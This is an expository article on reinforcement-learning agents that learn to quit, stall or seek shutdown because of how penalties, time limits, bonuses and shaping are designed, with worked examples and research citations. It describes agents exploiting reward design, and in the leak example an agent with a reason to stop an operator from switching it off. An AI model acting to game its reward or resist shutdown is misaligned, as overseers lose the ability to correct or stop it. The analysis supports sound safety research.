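A model may give short answers for reasons other than a length penalty. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, training without a length penalty shortened the MATH-500 responses by about a quarter. Right answers already tend to be shorter than wrong ones. Fatemi and colleagues found that one model's right answers on the same problems averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. When they trained a similar model on eight problems that it could sometimes solve, its responses across four benchmarks shrank by more than half, and its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%.

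The examples a model was trained to imitate also affect how long its answers are. The Llama model in *Selective Latent Thinking* was fine-tuned on written solutions and averaged only 78 tokens per GSM8K answer before any length penalty. DeepScaleR, which learned from another model's long reasoning, averaged 1,700 tokens on the same kind of problem.

An instruction can make a model stop early without any training. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompts discouraging tool use reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. For one small Qwen model, each call skipped on a hard task reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much as one skipped on an easy task.

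When a response fills the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, it is cut off even if the model hasn't finished. The model doesn't end the response itself in this case, but a penalty for running over the limit can give it a reason to stop early. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a reward of −1 for a response that runs over the limit and 0 for a wrong answer within it. A model that is more likely to run over the limit than to find the right answer therefore scores better by giving a wrong answer quickly.

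Responses can become very short even without an explicit length penalty. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on four problems it couldn't solve, this time with a reward of 0 for every wrong answer. Its responses soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Since all the rewards were equal, only a separate penalty for departing from the original model's behavior still influenced training. The researchers suggest that shorter responses probably incurred less of this penalty, in which case it indirectly penalized length.

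*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a model that answers questions about sound. Under ordinary GRPO, its responses shrank almost to nothing because brief answers without reasoning were enough to earn the reward. The paper's proposed training method kept the length steady, but the responses grew without limit when the experimenters removed its length penalty.

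## How can early termination be prevented without teaching the agent to stall?

Developers of language models can avoid rewarding a hasty wrong answer by penalizing length only when the answer is right. The corridor robot is penalized at each step, before it has succeeded or failed, so its designer needs other remedies. Most of these raise the penalty for failing or lower the penalty for continuing. If the designer overdoes either one, the robot may stall, staying safely where it is and never doing the task.

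### How large a terminal penalty should be

If the corridor has no goal reward, the step penalty c is 1, and γ is 0.99, a robot that stands still forever loses c/(1 − γ) = 100 points. A terminal penalty F above 100 makes falling worse than standing still forever, so no robot has a reason to fall on purpose. In the corridor, the robot also receives the step penalty when it falls, so any F above 99 is enough, however far away the drop is. Without discounting, the total penalty for standing still forever has no limit, so no terminal penalty can give the same guarantee.

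A penalty of this size deters even a robot with no chance of reaching the goal. A much smaller penalty is enough for a robot that always reaches it. That robot loses 9.56 points by walking to the goal, which is better than falling once F exceeds about 7.65.

It might seem safest to choose a huge penalty, but robots also fall by accident while trying to reach the goal. The table gives the expected returns for a robot that falls in one attempt out of five, assuming that every attempt lasts ten steps:

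| Penalty for falling (F) | Walk off the edge | Stand still forever | Try for the goal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −100 | −9.6 | Walk off the edge |
| 10 | −11.9 | −100 | −11.4 | Try for the goal |
| 100 | −101.0 | −100 | −27.8 | Try for the goal |
| 1,000 | −992.0 | −100 | −192.3 | Stand still forever |

For this robot, trying for the goal is best when F is between about 9.4 and 495. For a robot that falls in half its attempts, the range is narrower, from about 14 to 198. As the chance of success shrinks towards zero, both limits approach 99. When F is exactly 99, the robot loses 100 points whether it falls or stands still, so it does better by trying if it has any chance of reaching the goal.

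Penalties far above 99 make the robot too cautious. When F is 1,000, trying is better than standing still only if the robot falls in fewer than about one attempt in ten. An untrained robot probably falls more often than that, so training would push it towards standing still, and it would get little of the practice it needs to improve. Similarly, the robot on Russell and Norvig's slippery grid walks into walls to avoid risk when the rewards and penalties at the exits are much larger than the penalty for each step.

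A terminal penalty can also help an agent learn. *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* proves that, under certain assumptions, its penalty for bad endings leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. That suits a game in which good play already scores best. In the original corridor, however, falling ranks first, so a penalty that preserved the ranking would leave falling as the best policy.

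### Charging after the fall

A designer can get the penalty of 99 without calculating it by making the absorbing state at the bottom of the drop give −1 at every step instead of 0. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties after the fall add up to 99. The learned absorbing-state rewards used in imitation learning work similarly, but a program estimates their size from demonstrations. The penalties must stop when the robot reaches the goal. If they continued after both endings, every run would have the same return and the robot would have no reason to move.

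The designer can also stop ending episodes at failure and run every episode for a fixed number of steps. In a run of 100 steps without discounting, a robot that falls and a robot that stands in place both score −100, while a robot that walks to the goal still scores −10.

Letting an episode continue after the agent fails wastes training time. If a walker falls on step 20 of a 1,000-step episode and can't get up, it spends 98% of the episode on the ground. *Marathon Environments* (2019), which describes a set of simulated control tasks, recommends ending episodes early to spare the agent unhelpful observations and speed up training. Its software also has a TerminateNever setting for designers who want to keep the episode running. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019) tests a stricter rule that ends any episode in which the agent leaves the states an expert would visit. Agents trained under this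 rule needed far less practice.

Continuing after a fall can also teach the agent to make do with its new position, as happened with Irpan's HalfCheetah.

To save training time, a designer can stop the simulation at the fall and apply all the remaining step penalties at once. With discounting and no time limit, this combined penalty is always 99. In an undiscounted run of fixed length, it equals the number of steps left, so the agent needs access to the current time step to predict it.

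### When the clock ends the episode

When an episode ends at a fixed time limit, the training program must label the ending as a truncation so that the algorithm still counts the rewards expected afterwards. Pardo and colleagues extend this rule to every cutoff that the environment didn't cause. A program that merges Gymnasium's separate signals for termination and truncation breaks the rule.

This error can make stalling look cheap. Suppose episodes last 20 steps, the robot doesn't know how much time is left, and the program labels the time limit as a termination. A robot that stands still for the whole episode is in the same state at all 20 steps. Nineteen updates include the value of continuing and one leaves it out, so on average the estimate v settles where

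v = −1 + 0.95 × 0.99 × v

which gives about −16.8 instead of the correct −100. Now take the robot that falls in one attempt out of five, with a terminal penalty of 100. Trying for the goal costs it 27.8 points on average. With the correct label, trying is much better than standing still. With the wrong label, standing still appears to be better, so the robot stalls although the designer chose a sensible penalty.

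Pardo and colleagues measured the effect of the label in a grid task with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Their agent learned partly from a store of past steps. A larger store made learning much worse when the label was wrong, but made almost no difference when it was right. The agent also learned much faster with the right label. *Learning to Locomote* reports that the same correction helped simulated walkers trained with a different algorithm, TD3. The improvement was clearest for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often.

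The correction relies on a good estimate of what would happen after the cutoff. If every episode is short and starts in the same place, the agent may never visit the states that matter later. Pardo and colleagues recommend randomizing the starting states so that the agent sees more of those later states.

### Letting the training system stop an episode

With correct labels, the training system can also cut off unpromising episodes to save time. *The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called LEAST, short for "learn to stop". At each step, LEAST compares the estimated value of the agent's current action with the median estimate at the same step of recent episodes, and resets the environment if the current estimate is too low. It allows lower estimates when the agent still seems to have a lot to learn from its situation, and it starts cutting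 episodes only after an initial period of training.

In tests with three algorithms on four simulated movement tasks, LEAST improved learning speed and final scores overall, although the scores could vary more from run to run. On one task where the agent worked from images, training converged about 30% faster.

LEAST saves training time by cutting short episodes that look unpromising, without making an early ending more rewarding. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the program stores each step without marking it as an ending, and the learning target still includes the value of the next state, so a cut doesn't cancel any future penalties. If the program labeled each cut as a termination and the rewards were negative, the agent could gain by getting into states that looked unpromising.

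The system also needs reasonable estimates before it can decide which episodes to cut. *ESPO* (2026) uses a related rule that tolerates more deviation when the predicted return is high. It keeps the rule off until its return predictor is stable.

### Paying the agent to continue

A survival bonus is a fixed reward for every step on which the agent hasn't failed. It reduces the net penalty for continuing, and if it is larger than the step penalty, the agent receives a net reward for each additional step.

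In the corridor, a bonus for every step is the same as adding a constant to every reward, so it can make walking to the goal the best choice only if reaching the goal is also rewarded. Suppose the goal is worth 5 and γ is 0.99. Without a bonus, the robot scores −4.99 by walking to the goal and −1.99 by falling. A bonus between about 0.40 and 1.05 per step makes walking to the goal the best choice. Below that range, falling is still better. A bonus of 1.1 is too large because each step then brings a net reward of 0.1, which makes standing still forever worth 10, compared with 5.52 for walking to the goal.

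*Learning to Locomote* tested survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker, with ten training runs for each. The bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. Without a bonus, the walker tended to learn to fall forward, because a basic gait was too hard to discover. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance and never stepped forward.

Mania, Guy and Recht report similar stalling in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018). They trained simulated robots by making random changes to a policy and keeping the direction of change that scored better. When tasks included per-step bonuses, this method produced robots that stood still for the whole episode. The Humanoid task gives a bonus of 5 per step, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000 points. Earlier work had treated 2,500 points on this task as success.

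Mania and colleagues solved this by subtracting the bonus during training, and their humanoid then scored over 6,000 points. Removing the bonus helped in their experiments but hurt in *Learning to Locomote*. The experiments used different training methods and simulators, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Mania and colleagues suggest that designers added the bonuses to help policies that choose actions partly at random, whose randomness keeps the robot moving. Their policies were deterministic. A bonus that works with one training method may therefore cause stalling with another.

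Designers still use survival bonuses. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, uses one to discourage early termination and raise the total reward. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) gives its bonus a weight of 0.2, compared with a combined 0.8 for two terms that reward matching a target speed. It describes the bonus as discouraging early termination "without shaping behavior". The walker that learned only to balance suggests that a bonus can do this only if it is small compared with the reward for moving.

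### Guidance that cancels out

Sometimes completing the task already scores best, but the agent hasn't discovered how to do it. In that case potential-based shaping can guide learning without changing which policy is best. It adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward at each step, where Φ(s) is the potential of the state the agent leaves and Φ(s′) is the potential of the state it enters. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analyzed this form in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They proved that it preserves the best policy, and that other kinds of added reward may not, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

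Over an episode of N steps, with the usual discounting, the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Only the final term depends on what the agent does, so the guarantee requires a potential of zero at every terminal state.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent starts in a state with a potential of 0 and can reach either of two endings in one step. One ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the ending with an original reward of 0. The same happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.10. Setting both final potentials to 0 restores the original rewards of 0 and 100.

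Grześ earlier proposed setting the added reward to zero on the last step, but this doesn't solve the problem because the states just before the endings can also have different potentials. He also points out that Ng and colleagues dealt with the added rewards in goal states but not with the potentials of those states.

His rule also applies to a time limit if the return stops there. But if the algorithm adds an estimate of later rewards after a cutoff, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, the last state should keep its usual potential, because the estimate already includes the later shaping terms that cancel it.

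*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a program that learns its potentials won't necessarily learn to set them to zero when an episode ends, so the programmer has to do this explicitly.

Correct shaping can still mislead an agent early in training. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent has to fetch coffee without breaking any decorations, and breaking one ends the episode. The potentials are negative until the episode ends and zero when it does, so breaking a decoration brings an immediate reward of 0.9 or 1.0, compared with 0.09 or 0.1 for a step that makes no progress. Completing the task still has the highest return, but the agent has to learn this despite the immediate reward for breaking decorations.

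The guidance can also disappear when an algorithm learns only from total returns. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* notes that if only the goal gives a reward and the final potentials are set to zero, every run that misses the goal gets the same return, whether it almost succeeded or failed immediately. The paper's shaping method deliberately keeps the final potentials, which gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

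### How to detect the fault

Return can rise because an agent is getting better at the task or because it is learning to quit. To tell which, a designer can record why each episode ended and plot episode length against the success rate. Shorter episodes probably mean the agent is getting faster if successes are increasing, but may mean it is learning to quit if failures are increasing. If more and more episodes reach the time limit without success, the agent may be stalling.

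The designer can also compare the agent's score with the scores for quitting at once and for doing nothing. For Humanoid, the score for doing nothing is almost 5,000, so a score of 4,900 is no evidence that the robot can walk.

Another test is to add a small constant to every reward and retrain the agent. The constant can change the best policy only if episodes differ in length, so a consistent change in behavior over several training runs suggests that the agent was responding to episode length. Freire and colleagues built this comparison into their paired EarlyTerm tasks.

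The test can miss the fault if the constant is too small. Adding 0.5 to every reward makes walking to the goal the best choice in the corridor with a goal worth 5, but falling is still best in the corridor without a goal reward.

The designer should compare the agents on a measure that leaves out the added constant, such as the success rate or the original reward. *Learning to Locomote*, for example, tested all its walkers without the survival bonus. If the tests had included it, a walker trained with a bonus of 5 per step could have earned 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps.

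## Which other designs make shutdown the cheapest outcome?

A designer can give a system an incentive to stop without writing a step penalty. Designers score many systems on a running total of something bad, such as safety violations, side effects or prediction errors, and a system that is switched off may add nothing more to that total. Shutdown gives the lowest total when penalties accumulate while the system runs, none count after it stops, and the system can cause the shutdown.

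The corridor robot meets all three conditions. If its steps weren't penalized, it would have nothing to escape by falling. If the penalties continued at the bottom of the drop, falling wouldn't end them. If a wall closed off the drop, the robot could end the penalties only by reaching the goal. Even when all three conditions hold, a large enough reward for continuing can outweigh the penalties avoided by stopping, as in the stopping inequality.

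A system that can't switch itself off can still cause its own shutdown if it can provoke people into switching it off. In the model by Tennenholtz and colleagues, a passenger stops the car, but the agent's driving affects how soon this happens.

### Missing probability as death

Martin and colleagues give the most general account of this incentive. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that can learn any environment whose rules a computer program could express. AIXI starts with every such program as a possible description of the world and gives simpler programs more weight. As observations arrive, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them, and it always takes the action with the highest expected return under the weighted mixture. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for proofs because it assumes little about its environment.

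Some of the programs stop producing predictions partway through, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to a red light and 30% to a green one, and no other observation is possible. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 10% as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. AIXI chooses each action from the history up to its latest observation, so if no observation arrives, it can't choose another action.

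Their Theorem 5 shows that this kind of death is equivalent to an absorbing state with zero reward. For any environment with missing probability, we can build a second one with an extra observation that stands for death. This observation has exactly the missing probability, gives zero reward, and repeats forever once it has appeared. Every policy has the same value in both environments because the new terms in the sum are all zero. AIXI therefore acts as if death were worth zero, although nothing in its definition assigns death a value. The equivalence requires a reward of zero, so a designer who adds an explicit death state with a reward of −5 creates a different problem, in which the agent may behave differently.

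Theorems 7 and 8, described earlier, show that the agent avoids certain, immediate death if no reward is negative and seeks it if every reward is negative. Both assume that rewards are bounded and that some available action always has a nonzero value. The agent already knows how its environment works, so mistaken beliefs can't explain its choices. Martin and colleagues suggest that a death-seeking agent could serve as a safety tripwire.

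*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with merely risky actions, which the two theorems don't cover. At each step an agent can take a safe action for a reward of 1 or a risky one for a reward of 2, but the risky action has a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first reward counts half, the second a quarter, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. If the rewards are −1 and −2 instead, these values become −1 and −2/3, so the agent prefers the risky action, even though its penalty is twice as large on every step the agent survives.

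Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance, so that it could belong to any continuation of the history. One cautious rule assigns it to the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation gives zero, and the agent behaves exactly as before. With rewards of −1 and −2, however, the worst continuation gives −2 forever. The risky policy then has a value of −2, and the agent chooses the safe policy. Negative rewards therefore make an agent seek death only if it values the time after death at zero. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance alone doesn't justify such a pessimistic rule.

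### What an agent learns by surviving

AIXI has to learn whether its environment is dangerous, and it can only learn from observations it survives to receive. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two descriptions of the world, which are identical except that in one the agent has a 10% chance of dying at each step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous description by 0.9. After 20 steps the agent gives that description a probability of about 11%, and after 50 steps about 0.5%, even if it is true.

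Theorem 10 states this in general. If the true environment is risky and the agent also considers a safe version of it, the agent's odds for the risky version over the safe one never rise, and they fall whenever it survives a real danger. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky version, and the agent can't learn from that. Theorem 11 shows that, in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows shrinks towards zero. This result relies on AIXI giving more weight to simpler programs, while Theorem 10 also holds for agents that weight their hypotheses differently.

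AIXI's growing confidence that it will survive covers only dangers it has faced. If one action always leads off a cliff and AIXI never takes that action, its experience fits a deadly cliff and a harmless one equally well, so it may keep believing the cliff would kill it.

Both theorems concern beliefs, and whether an agent tries to stop depends on whether it believes it can. The theorems hold whatever the sign of the rewards, so an agent with negative rewards that keeps trying an exit with a 10% chance of working would come to expect the exit to fail, though the real chance is still 10%.

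### Budgets of safety costs

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent collects rewards as usual while a separate total tracks the cost assigned to unsafe events. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit. In the speed tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used benchmark, a simulated robot gets more reward for moving faster but incurs a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit. Researchers often set the cost limit at 25 per episode.

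*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) defines the cost as a sum of terms that are never negative, counted until the task ends or reaches its time limit. Ending an episode early therefore never raises its cost and often lowers it. The budget also applies to an average over many episodes. If a policy has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten, its average cost is 10, whether the robot ran carefully in the 90 episodes or fell over at the start of each.

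In some tasks, failing doesn't end the episode, so an agent can't use it to stop penalties from accumulating. According to *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), HalfCheetah, Swimmer and all the navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium always run until the time limit.

Falling to end an episode is a poor choice for a robot that has learned a higher-scoring way to stay within its cost budget. Suppose that the budget is 25 and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. Running fast earns 3 points a step with a cost of 1, and running slowly earns 1.5 points a step with no cost. A robot that runs fast for 25 steps and then falls earns 75 points, while one that runs slowly throughout earns 1,500.

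Many algorithms, however, enforce the budget by multiplying the cost by a number λ, subtracting the result from the reward, and raising λ for as long as the average cost is over budget. If λ reaches 5, each fast step has a net reward of −2. A robot that has only learned to run fast then scores −2,000 for a full episode and −2 for falling on its first step, so training favors falling. Frequent falls also bring the average cost within the budget, so the algorithm stops raising λ even though the robot hasn't learned to run slowly.

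Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, tested a method of this kind, PPO-Lagrangian, on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. It stayed within the budget in 96% of cases, more than any other method they tried, but failed to reach high rewards. Low reward and low cost could result from caution or from early falls, which can't be told apart from the two totals. One task, in which a walker has to avoid hazards on a path, discourages falls directly by giving them their own cost, which acts as a terminal penalty.

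Other designs apply a cost only when an episode ends in failure. For its comparisons with constrained methods, *SafeExplorer* (2026) sets a cost of 1 for an episode that ends with the robot in an unhealthy state, and no cost for any other step or for reaching the time limit. The cost limit is 0.05, so without discounting, at most one episode in 20 may end in failure. Because no cost builds up during an episode, the robot can't lower its total by ending the episode early. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) likewise applies its constraint on falling only at the last step.

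In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) end an episode on purpose as soon as its cost exceeds the budget. They reason that an ideal policy never exceeds the budget, so the agent doesn't need to learn what to do afterwards. They prove that the best policy for the shortened task is also the best policy within the original budget, if the reward after the stop is low enough.

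Without that proviso, an agent could break the limit to stop early. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, each step before the goal gives −1, and the goal is ten steps away. A forbidden cell is two steps away, and entering it exceeds the budget and triggers the stop. If the reward after the stop is zero, the agent scores −2 by entering the cell and −10 by walking to the goal. Sun and colleagues' formula applies the reward after a stop to every remaining step, so if that reward is −0.1, entering the cell scores −2 − (98 × 0.1) = −11.8, which is worse than walking to the goal.

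Stopping at the limit also caps the recorded cost. *OmniSafe* (2023), which describes a software toolkit for constrained reinforcement learning, explains that some methods of this type show a cost of exactly 25.00 because the episode stops once the cost passes the limit. In the same tests, four unconstrained methods had average costs between about 450 and 880 on the Hopper speed task. The much lower cost of 25 doesn't by itself show that a robot has learned to keep to the speed limit.

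### When a violation cancels later rewards

A training program can also cut an agent's future rewards without stopping the simulation. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints, including limits on joint torque and the force on its feet. When the robot breaks a limit, the method multiplies the reward for that step and all later ones by 1 − δ, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the size of the violation. On average, this has the same effect on the return as ending the episode with probability δ. Because the simulation continues, the robot can practice recovering from the violation.

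This deters violations only if the rewards it cancels are positive. With δ = 0.25, breaking a limit lowers a robot's expected future reward from 50 points to 37.5, but raises it from −50 to −37.5. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative, which a designer can arrange by adding a constant to every reward.

In simulation on flat ground, Chane-Sane and colleagues' robot earned an average of 683 points and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time. A robot trained with an existing constrained method earned 593 points and exceeded a limit 8% of the time. When any violation canceled all later rewards, the robot earned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues explain that under this rule, an agent that breaks a limit gets no information about how to recover.

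Other robotics papers make the same assumption about positive rewards. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a controller that helps a walking exoskeleton recover from pushes. It explains that ending episodes on failure makes an agent more careful when rewards are always positive, but that otherwise "the agent tends to kill itself on purpose". *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the δ method to train a robot for obstacle courses, adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and sets any reward that is still negative to zero.

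The method can work even when some rewards are negative. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes non-negative rewards in its theory, but also tests its two algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which some rewards are negative. Both algorithms substantially reduced constraint costs compared with unconstrained training. A violation cancels part of the total reward the agent expects to earn later, so it should deter the agent as long as that total is positive.

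Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used the δ method to train a simulated spacecraft that catches tumbling debris with two arms. The original method measures each violation against the largest recent one, so a large violation in one phase of a mission can make δ very small for violations in a phase that needs more precision. They solved this by splitting such constraints into a loose limit for the whole mission and a tight limit during contact, each with its own scale. The spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials. The designers had to ensure that violations substantially lowered the agent's return in every phase. With negative rewards, violations would have raised it.

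### Penalties for side effects

A designer who wants a household robot to fetch a box without breaking or moving anything else may subtract a penalty from its reward for changes it makes to the room. Whether shutting down can lower this penalty depends on when the penalty applies and what baseline it uses to measure changes.

Suppose the job takes ten steps and the robot breaks a vase on the third. If it loses 1 point when the vase breaks and nothing afterwards, shutting down does not reduce its penalty. If it loses 1 point for every step on which the vase is broken, it loses 8 points by finishing the job but only 1 by shutting down immediately after the accident, even though the vase stays broken in both cases.

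A robot penalized for any difference from the room's original state will collect penalties when people move things, even if it only stands still. If the penalties stop at shutdown, shutting down gives the robot a lower total penalty than standing still. If they continue after shutdown, the robot can reduce them by preventing people from moving things.

The designer can instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The robot then incurs no penalty for standing still or for shutting down immediately, so the penalty gives it no reason to prefer one to the other. The robot may still refuse a useful job if the penalty for side effects would exceed the reward for the job.

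Shutting down can itself have side effects. For example, a robot that loses power while carrying a tray of plates may drop it. If the penalty only counts damage that happens while the power is on, it leaves out the broken plates. Extending the penalty to cover the minute after shutdown would include them, so the robot would get a smaller penalty by putting the tray down first.

### Surprise and the dark room

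The free-energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes living things as systems that minimize surprise. Surprise here is a number calculated from the probability p of what the senses register:

surprise = −log p

With natural logarithms, an event with a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0, one with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) distinguishes this quantity from the feeling of surprise, and describes its sum over an organism's life as "total lifetime surprise". *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) explains that an organism can't measure surprise directly. The organism therefore minimizes free energy, which is never less than surprise, by improving its model of the world or by acting to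 make its predictions come true.

Critics object that an organism that minimizes surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) raises the same problem for artificial agents, which could minimize prediction error by staying motionless in the dark. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) suggests that evolution favored humans who left dark rooms because leaving helped them survive. This might explain human behavior, but a machine built only to minimize surprise would still have an incentive to stay.

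Sitting in a dark room is a way of stalling, and shutdown could lower the total further. Suppose that a machine's ordinary work has a surprise of 2 per hour and that the room has a surprise of 0.01. Over 1,000 hours, working adds up to 2,000 and the room to 10, while immediate shutdown adds up to 0 if counting stops there. Only a perfectly predictable room would do as well as shutdown. (This assumes separate events with ordinary probabilities. For continuous measurements the formula uses probability densities, which can exceed 1, so surprise can be negative and a longer run can lower the total.)

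A machine that minimized its average surprise per hour would have no such reason to stop, because its average in the room is 0.01 whether it runs for one hour or 1,000. *Inference of Affordances* states the principle in terms of expected surprise, which is an average, so an argument about lifetime totals doesn't automatically apply to it.

The answer also depends on where the probabilities come from. The same paper presents the principle as an account of how living things keep their bodies in stable states, and Özkural (2017), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part III*, connects it with self-preservation. If the probabilities describe how an animal normally lives, a week in a dark room without food is improbable and therefore surprising. Death would be even more surprising if the total included surprise after death, because a dead body soon leaves the range of temperatures and chemical states in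 which the animal lives. If the total stops at the animal's last sensation, death adds no surprise to it, however improbable the death was.

### Keeping to a set point

A set point is a target value that a system is designed to maintain, such as the temperature chosen on a thermostat. Suppose a heating controller loses 1 point per minute for each degree between the room's temperature and a set point of 20 degrees. The room starts at 15 degrees and warms by half a degree a minute. The controller loses 5 points in the first minute, 4.5 in the second and so on, for a total of 27.5 points before the room reaches 20 degrees.

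If penalties stop counting when the controller switches itself off, it can avoid them all by switching off at the start. If counting continues for 100 minutes and the room stays at 15 degrees, switching off leads to a penalty of 500 points. Once the room is at 20 degrees, a controller that could hold it there perfectly would receive no further penalty, so it would gain nothing by switching off. In a real room, drafts and open doors cause small deviations, so every extra minute is likely to add to the penalty.

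The designer could instead give the controller 10 points a minute minus the deviation in degrees. It would still do best to keep the room at 20 degrees, but it would earn 972.5 points over the 100 minutes and nothing by switching off at the start. Each extra minute adds to its total as long as the room is within 10 degrees of the set point. If the room were more than 10 degrees too cold and the controller couldn't warm it, switching off would again score higher.

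### Costs of the run and costs in the world

The controller's best choice depends on whether its score measures the temperature only while it is running or for the whole 100 minutes. Some penalties, such as one for the electricity a machine uses, naturally stop when the system shuts down. Damage to a building matters whether the system is on or off, but a scoring rule can ignore it after shutdown and so penalize it only while the system is on.

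Suppose a leak carries a penalty of 1 point a day for 100 days unless someone repairs it, and an agent can repair it in 10 days. If counting stops at shutdown, the agent loses 0 points by shutting down immediately and 10 by making the repair. If counting continues after shutdown, it loses 100 points by shutting down immediately and still loses 10 by making the repair. The agent's goal is to minimize the leak's total penalty in both cases, but in the second case this gives it a reason to stay on. It would also have a reason to stop an operator from switching it off halfway through the repair, because the total would be 100 instead of 10 if nobody else finished the work.

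An agent can have both kinds of cost. The table adds 0.5 points a day for running the agent:

| Choice | Total if counting stops at shutdown | Total if counting continues to day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | 0 | 100 |
| Repair the leak, then shut down | 15 | 15 |
| Repair the leak, then stay on | 60 | 60 |

When counting continues after shutdown, the agent does best to repair the leak and then shut down, which is probably what its owner wants. The repair prevents further damage, and shutting down afterward ends the daily penalty for running. If that penalty is more than 9 points a day, the agent loses fewer points by shutting down immediately than by making the repair.

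In reinforcement learning, the return usually counts only rewards received up to the end of the episode, so later damage has no effect unless the designer includes it. In the leak task, the designer could let the simulated leak continue after a shutdown and subtract the remaining damage from the final reward. This is the same remedy as penalizing the corridor robot for all its remaining steps when it falls.

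The penalty for shutting down also depends on what other people do afterward. If the owner would call a plumber who could stop the leak in five days, the agent would lose 5 points by shutting down and at least 10 by staying on to make the repair. The agent would therefore do better to shut down if it expected the owner to call the plumber, and to stay on if it expected nobody to come.

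## Would a trained agent want shutdown, and could that make it safer?

The calculations for the leaking building assume an agent that compares two totals and picks the lower one, but a trained agent may not compare anything. The corridor robot walks off the edge because training made the actions that led there more likely, and its policy may just be "go left". Whether it would also switch itself off in a new setting depends on what it has learned, which we can't determine from its behavior in the old corridor.

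### A habit or a goal

At least four descriptions fit a robot that always walks off the left-hand edge. It may have a habit of moving left, or it may seek ledges. It may seek whatever stops the penalties, or it may seek its own end. All four lead to the same two steps in the original corridor, so an experimenter has to change the corridor to tell them apart:

| Corridor after training | Habit of moving left | Seeks ledges | Seeks relief from penalties | Seeks its own end |
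|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall on the left, drop on the right | Walks into the wall | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Drop on the left leads to a lower floor where the penalties continue; a door on the right ends the run | Falls | Falls | Uses the door | Uses the door |
| Wall on the left; on the right, a mat that stops the penalties, then a door that ends the run | Walks into the wall | No prediction | Stays on the mat | Walks past the mat to the door |

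These tests only suit a robot that can recognize what is in front of it. The original robot receives just its cell number, so it can only have learned which way to move from each cell. A robot with a camera, trained in many different corridors, could have learned any of the four. For the last test, it would also need experience with mats and doors in separate corridors, so that the test is the first time it has to choose between them.

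Step penalties give no reason to expect a robot to seek its own end. Staying forever on a penalty-free mat and leaving through a door that ends the episode are both worth zero from then on, so training never favors the door over an equally close mat. It favors escaping the penalties, and ending the episode is one way to do that. The difference matters after training because deployed systems often receive no rewards or penalties. An agent that had learned to escape penalties might then have nothing to escape, while one that had learned to seek its own end would still look for the door.

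Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a suitable reward learns a different goal that also fit its training, and pursues that goal in new situations. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) give the example of an AI that is supposed to make a thousand paperclips but learns to make as many as it can.

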